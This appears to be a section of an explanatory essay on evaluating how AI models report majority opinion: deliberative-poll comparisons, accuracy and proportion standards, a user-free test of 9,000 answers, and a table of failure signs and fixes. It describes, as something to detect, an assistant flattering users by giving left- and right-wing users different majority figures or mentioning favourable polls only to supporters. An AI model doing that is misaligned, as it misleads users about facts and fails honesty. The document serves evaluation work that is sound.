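Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations. The relationship was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who talked about travel. The researchers take this as evidence that discussing the topic caused the relationship. That is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large, so a real relationship there would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some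 as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

The spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls but rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points after the chatbot conversations. That rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points after deliberation and did not measurably change after the chatbot conversations. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but didn't test this.

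The best argument for the standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinion should move. Participants in a deliberative poll hear from people who disagree with them and learn facts they didn't know. If they change their minds, it is mostly for reasons they accept. If a developer instead used a particular answer about taxes as the standard, everyone who disagreed with that answer would reject the standard.

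The researchers raise several objections themselves. Someone has to choose the experts and the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Results go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An assistant might sometimes inform people better than deliberation does, and penalising it for the difference would then be a mistake. Opinions can move in the same direction for different reasons, so the researchers advise against training models to match the benchmark.

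Deliberation is an imperfect standard for judging the influence of majority reports because it takes place in groups, where people can see what the others think and may conform. It also suits some questions better than others. Suppose 60% of people support a policy at first and only 50% do after deliberating. An assistant that accurately reports the 60% may push users in the opposite direction from deliberation. That is a reason to leave the figure out of an answer to "Should I support it?", but not to withhold it from someone who asks what people think.

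### Accuracy and proportion

When a user asks what others think, a simpler standard is whether the report makes their beliefs about others' opinions more accurate. Researchers can measure how far each person's guess is from the result of a good survey, before and after the report. They should average the individual errors rather than the guesses, since high and low guesses can cancel out. They should also ask about a related policy that the report didn't mention, because those guesses can become less accurate, as the German respondents' guesses about the car ban did. Researchers can apply this standard without judging which policies are good, but an assistant that fully meets it could still change the result of a referendum.

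For factual questions, researchers can test whether users' beliefs shift as much as the evidence justifies. In the earlier example of 100 people who split 55 to 45, a user with no prior view should end up about 98% confident in the majority if those people judged independently, but only 60% confident if they shared sources heavily. Researchers could tell one group of users that the people judged independently and another group that they shared sources heavily. If both groups ended up 75% confident, the first would be trusting the majority too little and the second too much, and the assistant would need to explain the difference better.

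This second test has no exact answer for moral questions, because nobody knows how reliable people are on them. Researchers can still check whether reports of a bare majority change users' beliefs less than reports of agreement between groups with opposing interests.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts how many people strengthen their initial belief and how many flip to the other side of a 0–100 scale. Flips are useful for predicting votes, but a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 10 to 45 doesn't. Neither count shows whether people had a good reason to change their belief, so both are better for describing an effect than for judging it.

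The accuracy standard should come first when users ask what people think, and the proportion standard when they ask what is true. For political advice, deliberation is a reasonable check, and developers should be concerned if a single sentence about a view's popularity shifts users' opinions a lot in either direction.

### Checking the answers without any users

The manipulation research also distinguishes how often a model behaves harmfully from how much it influences people. Without recruiting participants, developers can measure how often a model reports majority opinion in harmful ways.

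Researchers could start with 200 questions that a good recent survey has covered, each about a fixed population such as adults in the city. For each question, they would write five paraphrases and give each one three slants: neutral, assuming the policy is popular ("Why does everyone like the charge?") and assuming it is unpopular. They would then ask the assistant every version three times, posing as a user who mentions left-wing views, one who mentions right-wing views and one who mentions neither. That makes 45 versions of each question and 9,000 answers in total. Repeating some versions word for word would show how much answers vary by chance.

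The developers record whether each answer reports a majority opinion, which side it says the majority takes, and any figure, population and date it gives. Another model can do most of this if a person checks a sample of its work.

The first comparison is between the versions given to different users, and it doesn't need the survey. The share of residents who support the charge doesn't depend on who is asking, so if the assistant tells left-wing users 60% and right-wing users 45%, at least one figure is wrong. Omissions matter too, for example if the assistant mentions a favourable poll only to supporters.

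The second comparison is with the survey. Surveys have errors, so a 3-point difference means little, but naming the wrong side as the majority when the survey found 64% to 30% is a clear failure. For slanted questions, the developers should also check whether the assistant corrects a false assumption about what people think.

### Signs of failure and what to fix

| Sign | What to fix first |
|---|---|
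| The reported majority changes with the user's politics or the slant of the question | Have the assistant look up the survey before it writes the answer, and train it against flattery |
| The assistant often names the wrong side | Replace estimates from training with searches, and check the dates and populations |
| Users' guesses about others don't become more accurate | Put the figure in the answer itself, with its source, instead of "most people" |
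| Guesses about a related policy become less accurate | State exactly which policy the poll covered |
| Users who see the range are as sure of a close majority as users who don't | Explain the range in words, such as "supporters may not be a majority" |
| The figure moves users more when it comes from the assistant than from the pollster | Name the pollster next to the figure |
| Undecided users shift when they ask for advice on values | Leave the majority out unless they ask for it |
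| Opponents move further away from the majority | Remove wording that presents popularity as a reason to agree, then test again |

Some of these fixes can conflict. Naming the pollster may make a figure more believable, which could improve users' guesses about others but also increase the shift in their own opinions. Developers should therefore rerun the whole test after each change, not just the measure they were trying to improve.
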